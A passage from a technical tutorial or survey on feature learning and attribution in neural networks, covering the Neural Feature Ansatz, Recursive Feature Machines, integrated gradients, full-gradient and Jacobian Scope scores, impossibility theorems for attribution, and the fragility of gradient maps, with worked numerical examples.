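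These results depend on knowing r. Without the constraint, Xu and Yu show only that the best network's first layer contains the true subspace, possibly along with other directions. Their toy example, with ten inputs and the output (x₁ − 2x₂)³ plus noise, gave a stronger result. They limited the first layer to between one and ten dimensions. At ten, the layer can span the whole input space, so containing the true direction is uninformative, but the leading eigenvector of the layer's weight product still lined up closely with that direction.

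### The Neural Feature Ansatz

That observation suggests looking at how strongly the first layer weights each direction, and not only at which directions it spans. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that in a trained network

WᵀW ∝ AGOP

They call this the Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is a proposed form for a solution). For a direction v, vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, which measures how strongly the first layer responds to v. Under the ansatz, this squared length is proportional to the output's average squared sensitivity to v. The same relation should hold for each later layer, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's input.

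To test it, Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed the correlation between the entries of the two matrices. In networks trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the correlation was 0.993 for detecting stubble, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiles and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. On 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. For these tasks, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before forming WᵀW, so this median describes what training added to the weights.

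Two matrices can be highly correlated even when one is missing a direction. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(1, 0.2) have a correlation of 0.98, although only diag(1, 0.2) responds to the second input.

Even perfect agreement between weights and gradients would be evidence only about the model, not about which input directions truly indicate the class. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 images that each joined a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit, with both halves indicating the class. The matrices computed from the weights and from the gradients both concentrated on the digit. This correctly described the network but left out the object, which also indicated the class. Similarly, both matrices emphasized the eyes in a network trained to detect lipstick.

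A network can also reach high training accuracy before its gradients pick out the right feature. Another experiment used 500 photographs of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. When the network reached almost 100% training accuracy, its test accuracy was about 80% and the star did not yet stand out in WᵀW. With further training, the star's pixels gained weight and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

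Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain where the correlation comes from. Let K be the average outer product of the gradients with respect to Wx, the weighted sums that enter the hidden units. The chain rule gives

AGOP = WᵀKW

If K is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds exactly. Otherwise, it holds only if the directions in which W produces large values match the directions the rest of the network is sensitive to.

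Gradient descent tends to produce this match. Each training example changes W by a multiple of ∇s xᵀ, where ∇s is the gradient with respect to Wx, so updates to W move the hidden sums along the same directions that are represented in K. In a network trained on a sum of products of neighbouring inputs, K was far from the identity, but the correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was 0.93. Replacing K's eigenvectors with random ones lowered the correlation to 0.53. The correlation also depends on the random initial weights, which still contribute to WᵀW unless the changes made in training are much larger.

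### Recursive Feature Machines

The AGOP requires only a differentiable predictor, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues also use it to let kernel methods learn features. Their algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine, is the basis of the local models in xRFM.

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit a kernel regression in which the similarity of x and x′ decreases with their distance √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)).
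3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor at the training inputs, and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

Inputs that differ only along an unimportant direction become more similar after each round, so the next fit can share information between them. On the 121 tabular tasks, average accuracy was 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning and 79.37% for neural networks. On 12 CelebA tasks, the leading eigenvectors of M and of a neural network's first-layer product had a correlation above 0.99. Two quite different models therefore found nearly the same direction, which is some evidence that the direction comes from the data and not from the architecture. However, both models could be relying on the same misleading feature.

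Zhu and colleagues analyse one round of a variant that adds a small constant η to each diagonal entry of M, so that no direction shrinks to zero. Under the conditions of their recovery theorem, the new distance stretches every relevant direction by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η) relative to the irrelevant ones. For κ = 1 and η = 0.01, that factor is about 10. In their simulations, further rounds reduced the test error and the angle to the true subspace. Zhu and colleagues conjecture how much data the second fit needs but do not prove it.

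The added constant can also make the trace share misleading. It contributes ηd to the trace, and in their setting ηd grows without limit while the relevant directions' contribution stays bounded. The true subspace's share of the adjusted matrix's trace therefore tends to zero, even though the update stretches the right directions.

But the algorithm can only amplify directions that the first fit has picked up. If that fit misses a relevant direction, the update shrinks that direction relative to the others, which makes it harder to find in the next round.

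### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues show that even in the simplest networks the two matrices need not be proportional. A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions between them. Call two adjacent layers balanced if W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, where W₁ is the earlier one. If all adjacent layers start out balanced, and training follows the gradient in infinitesimally small steps, then at every moment

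W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

For L = 2, the AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁, and replacing W₂ᵀW₂ with W₁W₁ᵀ gives (W₁ᵀW₁)². Each further layer adds a factor of W₁ᵀW₁.

Taking a root keeps the eigenvectors but compresses the eigenvalues. In a five-layer network whose AGOP has eigenvalues of 32 and 1, the first-layer product has eigenvalues of 2 and 1. Judged by the weights alone, the leading direction would look twice as important as the other, but the output's squared sensitivity to it is 32 times as large. Ranking directions by the gradients is therefore safer than ranking them by the weights.

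If the layers start out unbalanced, the relation still emerges over time as long as training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. In one five-layer experiment, the cosine similarity between the first-layer product and the fifth root of the AGOP rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000. A similarity of around 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

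With activation functions, the relation can fail for every exponent. Tansley and colleagues show this with their example max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). A network with two hidden ReLU units computes it exactly if each unit reads one input. W is then the identity, and so is WᵀW, while the AGOP is

(1/4) [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Raising this matrix to a positive power α changes the ratio of its eigenvalues from 3 to 3^α. That ratio never equals 1, so no positive power of the matrix is a multiple of the identity. Apart from rescaling each unit's weights, this network is the only two-unit network without bias terms that computes the function.

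Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero restores the ansatz. WᵀW then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it is exactly proportional to the AGOP. The new unit does not affect the output, so the function and its AGOP are unchanged. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself.

### One matrix, many hidden representations

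The AGOP with respect to the input depends only on the function and the data, so it is the same for networks that compute the same function in different ways. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies how different such networks can be when the target is linear and the networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms.

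Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and the target is a. Since max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t, two hidden units with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and output weights 1 and −1 compute a exactly. Four hidden units with weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and output weights ½, −½, ½ and −½ also compute a exactly. The first pair gives (a + b)/2 and the second gives (a − b)/2, so b cancels and the sum is a.

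| Network | First-layer product WᵀW | Outer product of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Two units | diag(2, 0) | diag(1, 0) |
| Four units | diag(4, 4) | diag(1, 0) |

The gradients correctly show that neither output depends on b. But the hidden layer of the four-unit network responds to b as strongly as to a. Removing a hidden unit, for instance to make the network smaller, therefore makes the four-unit network's output depend on b, while the two-unit network's output still depends only on a.

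Tsikouras and colleagues prove that in any exact solution with two hidden units, both units point along the target direction or directly against it. With four or more hidden units, there are infinitely many exact solutions in which at least one unit points in another direction. These solutions have zero error on every example, so training would never leave one of them. But if training starts from sufficiently small weights and updates both layers after each example, every hidden unit ends up close to the target direction or its opposite. While the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero, so the target dominates the updates and pulls each unit towards one of these two directions.

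In a simulation with 1,000 hidden units and two inputs, the largest angle between any unit and its final direction first fell below 0.05 radians at step 3,540. The prediction error (half the mean squared error) did not fall below 10⁻⁶ until step 6,440. As with kernel regression, the directions emerged before the predictions became accurate. The proof requires small initial weights and covers only linear targets, for which ordinary least squares would find the direction immediately. If a trained network's history is unknown, finding out what its hidden units respond to requires examining the hidden layer.

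## Scoring the features behind a single decision

The matrix M describes what a network responds to across a whole dataset. Explaining a single decision, such as a rejected loan application or a misclassified photograph, requires scores for the features of that one input. These scores use the same derivatives, taken at the input x or along a path that ends at x.

### From the gradient to integrated gradients

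The simplest scores are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x), where f is the chosen output, such as a logit difference. A gradient map displays these sensitivities as an image. Gradient times input is meant to measure each feature's contribution relative to setting that feature to zero.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a one-input example in which gradient times input fails:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

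The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. But gradient times input is also 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′, called the baseline, to x:

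IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∂ᵢf is the partial derivative with respect to feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)∂ᵢf is the rate at which f changes with α, and integrating that rate along the path gives the total change in f. The proof requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the path. It does not cover max(a, b) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because max(a, b) has no gradient where a = b.

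With one input, completeness fixes the score, so changing the baseline changes the score directly.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of path with slope 1 | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, an average over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests using 20 to 300 points and recommends checking that the scores add up to the change in output. In the example with baseline 0, 20 points give 0.9 and 200 give 0.99, so the check would show that 20 are too few.

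### What the baseline and the path decide

With several inputs, the choice of baseline also affects how credit is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product ab at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½, but with the baseline (1, 0), a gets 0 and b gets 1, because only b differs from its baseline value.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, vectors of zeros. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat's fur gets no credit even if the network uses it to recognise the cat. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that average the scores over many baselines, often drawn from the data. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose which population to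 draw the baselines from. To explain why an applicant was rejected, for example, accepted applicants are probably a more useful comparison than all applicants.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on the results of integrated gradients for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of importance. The score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

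The straight path used by integrated gradients is also a choice. For min(a, b) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), a is the smaller input all along the path, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output rises only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in half of the orderings. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference between these answers somewhat subjective, but argues that a few reasonable requirements single out the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves four corrected versions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers completeness too restrictive and drops it.

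### Crediting the bias terms

A network's bias terms are constants that it adds to its weighted sums. In a ReLU network without them, doubling the input doubles the output, and more generally f(kx) = kf(x) for any positive k. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so gradient times input adds up to the output exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extend this to networks with biases. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which gives

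f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

where b lists all the biases. The full gradient consists of the input gradient and, for each bias, its value times the output's derivative with respect to it.

The example function f(x) = c₁ − max(0, c₂ − x) has two biases, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1. At x = 2, the maximum is 0, so small changes in x or c₂ don't affect the output, and c₁ gets all of the output of 1. At x = 0.5, the input gets 0.5, c₁ gets 1, and c₂ gets −1. These three terms add up to the output of 0.5.

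| Method | Result at x = 2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Sensitivity |
| Gradient times input | 0 | Contribution relative to zero, reliable only if f is close to linear |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | Contribution relative to the baseline |
| Full gradient | 0 for the input, 1 for c₁ | Sensitivity to the input, plus the biases' contributions |

The full gradient needs no baseline, but it may credit biases, which are constants inside the network that mean little to a loan applicant. The credit each bias gets also depends on how the network is built. For example, x − max(0, x − 1) computes the same function as the original network with a single bias of −1. At x = 0.5 that bias gets 0, while the original network's two biases get 1 and −1, so only the total is the same.

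Srinivas and Fleuret use the decomposition to combine two properties that one might want from feature scores, and they prove that ordinary scores cannot have both. The first is that in each region where a ReLU network is linear, the scores depend only on the network's weights and constant there, as the gradient does. The second is that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. A linear piece with d inputs has d weights and one constant, and d scores cannot encode these d + 1 numbers (assuming the scores vary continuously with the weights). The full gradient has both properties because it includes extra entries for the biases.

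They also argue that integrated gradients can be counter-intuitive. The function a + 2max(0, a − 1) + 3b − 2max(0, b − 1) is a continuous version of their example. Its gradient is (3, 1) wherever both inputs exceed 1. From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4), so the ranking reverses although the sensitivities stay the same. But each score equals the value of the terms containing that input, so the scores are correct as contributions and seem wrong only if they are read as sensitivities.

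For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the input and bias terms into one heatmap, called FullGrad, by taking absolute values, rescaling and adding, so its values no longer sum to the output. Leaving out the absolute values and the rescaling helped in a test where signs mattered but hurt in their two main tests, so they advise choosing the processing to suit the application.

### Using the averaged matrix for one input

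The averaged matrix M can be used to filter the gradient at a single input x. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the top k eigenvectors of M. The projection VVᵀ∇f(x) keeps the part of the gradient that lies along the directions to which the network is most sensitive on average. If the discarded part is mostly noise, the projection gives a cleaner attribution map. Averaged over the data, the squared length of the discarded part equals the sum of the remaining eigenvalues of M.

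That average can hide a large loss at one input. Suppose a logit difference is 3a + 5max(0, c − 3), where a and c are independent and standard normal. The second term is active for only 0.135% of inputs, so M has an eigenvalue of about 9 almost exactly along a, and one of about 0.03 almost exactly along c. Keeping only the first direction discards less than 0.4% of the trace. But at a = 1 and c = 4, the gradient is (3, 5) and its projection is about (3, 0), which discards 73% of the squared length and almost all of the c component. The share of the squared length that the projection keeps is therefore worth reporting for each input.

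Integrated gradients can also score each eigenvector's contribution. A straight path stays straight in eigenvector coordinates, so the scores still add up to the change in output. In the example, with baseline (0, 0), the logit difference changes by 8. About 3 of that comes from the leading direction and about 5 from the direction that appeared negligible in the average.

### Scoring the words a language model used

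A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It represents each input token as a vector, called an embedding, so one needs a single score for a whole vector of inputs. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compute it from the model's final hidden state y, which a matrix W converts into logits Wy. Let Jₜ be the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. For a chosen vector v, the token's influence is

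‖vᵀJₜ‖

A token's influence is the largest rate at which v·y can change when that token's embedding moves. A single vector-Jacobian product gives the influence of every token. The three variants use different vectors v.

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of W for a particular next token, so it measures the sensitivity of that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the leading eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, the Fisher information with respect to y. This is the direction in which a small change in y alters the predicted probabilities most.
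- **Temperature Scope** uses y divided by its length. A longer y multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the prediction more confident.

Semantic Scope uses a single logit, so a shift common to all logits can change its scores. Such a shift doesn't affect the other two variants. Fisher Scope is an approximation because it uses only one direction, which accounted for about 37% of the Fisher matrix's trace on average in a small LLaMA model. Using up to 256 directions improved its test results only slightly.

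In one example, Semantic Scope traced LLaMA's prediction of the word "liberal" to "Columbia" earlier in the sentence, and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". A plausible map can still be unfaithful, so Liu and colleagues also ran deletion tests. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. They used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and IWSLT2017, where it predicts the last word of an English translation from German. The table gives the average fall for three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

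| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best Scope significantly beat the better of the two older methods in ten of the twelve combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on Gemma-3 4B translation. The ten wins were small, between 0.03 and 0.16. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it sets the best of three Scopes against the best of two older methods, chosen on the same passages.

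The results depend on what replaces the deleted tokens. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for a linear model, replacing inputs with zeros favours gradient times input and integrated gradients, while replacing them with random noise favours plain gradients. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all twelve combinations, including the one that integrated gradients had won with zeros. But on the two Gemma models, all five methods scored within 0.06 of each other.

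Liu and colleagues also examined why integrated gradients often did badly. Near the zero baseline, where the embeddings resemble no real text, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, which language models tend to attend to regardless of content. These gradients dominated the average over the path and obscured "Columbia". This is evidence against the zero baseline for such models, though not against every baseline. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its integrated-gradients vector, which discards the signs and loses completeness. The Scopes lack signs too, so they cannot show whether a token made a prediction more or less likely.

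### What complete scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

People often read a positive contribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which may be a single point.
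- **Linearity.** If f is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does the usual version of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

Suppose a user sees only the scores at x and must decide between two descriptions of how the output varies with a feature near x, for example "rising" and "falling". Each description has a worst-case probability of a correct answer, taken over the models that fit it. The theorem shows that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. It assumes that part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of x being described. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave as described near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which ReLU networks can represent.

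The proof changes the model far from x while leaving it the same near x. For a function f of one feature, completeness makes the score equal to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. These changes can give that average, and therefore the score, any value. A model that rises near x can therefore have the same score as one that falls there. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

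Three functions show this at x = 2 with baseline 0. Each is 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so every complete method gives each a score of 1.

| Function | Complete score | Gradient at 2 | Output at 1.9 | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always show whether a feature matters within a small enough neighbourhood of the input.

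The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that errors are also common on average in a simple family of functions, ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline distribution of mean 0 and variance between ½ and 1, the score has the wrong sign for about 30% of the functions.

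They also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test inputs. They used each method's attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. On the tabular datasets, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input). On images, every method was close to chance at judging single pixels.

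The first task put contribution scores at an unnecessary disadvantage because it treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would help. For the linear function 3a at a = −1, with a baseline of 0, the score is −3, although raising a raises the output. Features in the tables had a mean of zero, so about half of their values would be negative, and the sign of the score would be nearly useless even for a linear model. Dividing the score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would fix this. The sign problem may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value is then below the baseline. The theorem is not affected, because it allows the user to process the scores in any way.

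Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it directly by evaluating the model. For the three functions in the table, two evaluations, at 1.9 and 2.1, show whether the output rises or falls. Questions about several features at once take more evaluations. To find out whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move an output by more than 1%, they try random changes and look for one that does. If the output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect an existing effect more than 90% of the time, and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proposes scoring groups of features. It proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

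The theorem does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, Jacobian Scopes or the input part of the full gradient, because their scores need not add up to the change in output. The proof also excludes the version of SHAP that preserves correlations between features, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it. The image experiments show that methods outside the theorem are not necessarily reliable. A gradient describes the model only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input, so it may not predict the effect of a 10% change in a feature.

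## When the network is not smooth enough for its gradients to inform

A gradient predicts the effect of a change in the input only over distances where the gradient itself stays about the same. Those distances can be very short in networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(t, 0), where t is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so it outputs t when it is on and zero when it is off. As long as no unit switches on or off, each layer is a linear function plus a constant, and so is the whole network. Input space is therefore divided into regions where the gradient is constant, and the gradient usually jumps at the borders between them.

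The borders between regions have no volume, so the gradient exists at almost every input. But Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, point out that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, two ReLU units can compute 2max(x, 0) − 4max(x − ½, 0), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and returns to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, have 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1. Each piece is about 0.001 wide and has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, although the output stays between 0 and 1. The gradient is therefore useless for predicting how the output changes when x rises by 0.01, even though it is exact at almost every point.

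Trivedi and Wang's theorem on estimating the averaged matrix assumes that the gradients of the true class probabilities are bounded and uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for any tolerance, there is one distance that works everywhere, so that the gradients at any two points closer than that distance differ by less than the tolerance. A ReLU network's gradients are bounded but not continuous. Rounding off the kinks would satisfy the assumption but would not necessarily make the gradients informative.

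### A ripple that outranks a trend

Consider the smooth function

f(a, b) = a + e sin(b/e²)

with e = 0.1 and with a and b independent and standard normal. The second term is 0.1 sin(100b), a low wave that repeats every 0.063. Its derivative is 10 cos(100b), and since cos² averages ½, the mean squared derivative is 100 × ½ = 50. The wave's variance is 0.01 × ½ = 0.005.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | 50 |
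| Output variance | 1 | 0.005 |
| Mean squared central difference, step 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 |

The expected gradient outer product is therefore diag(1, 50). It ranks b first, with 98% of the trace, although a accounts for 99.5% of the output's variance. This is consistent with the Poincaré bound, which sets only an upper limit on the variance a feature contributes. Halving e makes the mismatch worse, because it multiplies b's mean squared derivative by four and divides the variance b contributes by four.

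The gradient of f is bounded and uniformly continuous, so a consistent estimator would converge to this matrix and to the wrong ranking. The ranking is wrong because the derivative with respect to b falls from 10 to 0 over a change in b of only 0.016, while b typically varies by about 1.

A central difference with step 0.5 compares the outputs at two inputs one unit apart, b + 0.5 and b − 0.5. The wave stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so the estimated slope cannot exceed 0.2, and a ranks first again. Any step above 0.071 restores the correct order in this example. The consistency theorem requires the step to shrink towards zero. This is right for estimating the matrix, but a small enough step puts these two features in the wrong order.

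### How quickly gradients change in real networks

Balduzzi and colleagues studied networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

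They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs to a plain network with L layers is 1/2ᴸ, or about 1 in 17 million for 24 layers. Two inputs count as typical if each turns on half the units in every layer and a quarter of the units are on for both. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the correlation fall much more slowly with depth. For 100 layers with skip connections and batch normalisation, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is multiplied by 0.1, and a correlation of 0.1 if it isn't scaled.

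On CIFAR-10 photographs, Balduzzi and colleagues measured the effective rank of the input gradients, which is the trace of their outer-product matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. This rank grew much faster with depth in networks without skip connections, so shattered gradients also flatten the spectrum of M. But the theory covers untrained networks, and they expect training to reduce the effect.

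In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph into a copy with noise too faint to see, and tracked a trained image classifier's derivative with respect to one pixel. The derivative fluctuated strongly, although the classifier was right at every point.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) ran a larger experiment on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using the network SqueezeNet. They compared each photograph's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after a barely visible change. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues. Two random rankings of 50,000 pixels would share only about 2%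 of their top 1,000, so the maps still overlapped more than chance would predict. Changes designed to disrupt the maps altered them much more than random changes did, without changing the predicted class. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain this fragility by nonlinearity combined with a large number of inputs. They use the one-layer model g(w·x), in which a small change δ alters each feature's score by a share of about (w·δ)g″/g′. If δ moves every input by the same small amount, in the direction of its weight's sign, the movements add up in w·δ. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over d inputs, w·δ is √d times the movement of one input, or 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. This shows how imperceptible changes can have large effects, but it doesn't explain changes in the features' ranking. Every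 score in this model changes by the same factor, so the ranking can change only in networks with more layers.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should look like. For each of six attribution methods, they adjusted 100 ImageNet photographs by gradient descent until each photograph's map, computed for the standard network VGG-16, resembled that of another photograph. A picture of a dog could receive the map of a cat. A penalty kept the network's output almost constant during the adjustment. No predicted class changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

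This search needs second derivatives, which are zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(βt))/β, is a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. They then checked the altered photographs on the original network.

They also proved a limit on such manipulation. When the input moves along a surface on which the output stays constant, the gradient, scaled to length 1, can change by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled. In a softplus network, that curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, provided the gradient's length stays above some positive number. The limit therefore weakens as β grows and softplus approaches ReLU. Two photographs that look nearly identical can also have very different maps, because the distance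 between them along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the output stay constant. The gradient can change by at most the path's length times the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the ripple example, the Hessian's size reaches 1,000, so the bound over a distance of 0.0157 is 15.7. The gradient's largest actual change over that distance is 14.1, close to the bound.

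None of these experiments shows that a gradient was wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues emphasise that the gradient correctly measured the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at both the original and the altered photograph. The maps are faithful to the model at each point, but they describe too small a neighbourhood to support a claim like "the network relies on the dog's ears".

### Averaging away the fluctuations

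Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. They recommended normal noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel, and found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these values by eye because they had no accepted numerical test of the quality of a gradient map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) increases the noise until the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, levels off. That rule is less subjective, but that much noise may hide much of what the network recognised.

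Sarpong and Commey show that the average is an exact gradient, but of a different function, namely f averaged over the same noise. In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.03 shrinks the wave to about 1% of its height, and b's mean squared slope falls from 50 to 0.006. Three details can undo this benefit:

- **Absolute values.** Some versions of SmoothGrad discard the signs before averaging. The average absolute slope of the wave is 6.4 however much noise one adds, so b still ranks first. Sarpong and Commey note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed function.
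- **Too few copies.** An average of 50 noisy slopes still contains random error. Its expected square is about 50/50 = 1, which ties b with a. With 5,000 copies it falls to about 0.02.
- **Squaring too early.** To use SmoothGrad in M, one must average the gradients around each input before forming the outer product. Averaging the outer products of the noisy gradients leaves b's entry at 50.

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad adds terms containing higher derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it. For a function like the ripple, the two descriptions agree, because the added terms together shrink the wave, as smoothing does. They don't agree for a ReLU network, whose higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The added terms would then be zero and leave the gradient unchanged, but averaging the gradient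 across several linear regions changes it.

Noise can also produce impossible inputs, such as pixels darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that this affects almost every SmoothGrad map and that about 12.6% of individual pixel values fall outside the valid range. It attributes part of the noise that remains in the maps to these values, and averaging over more copies would not remove that part.

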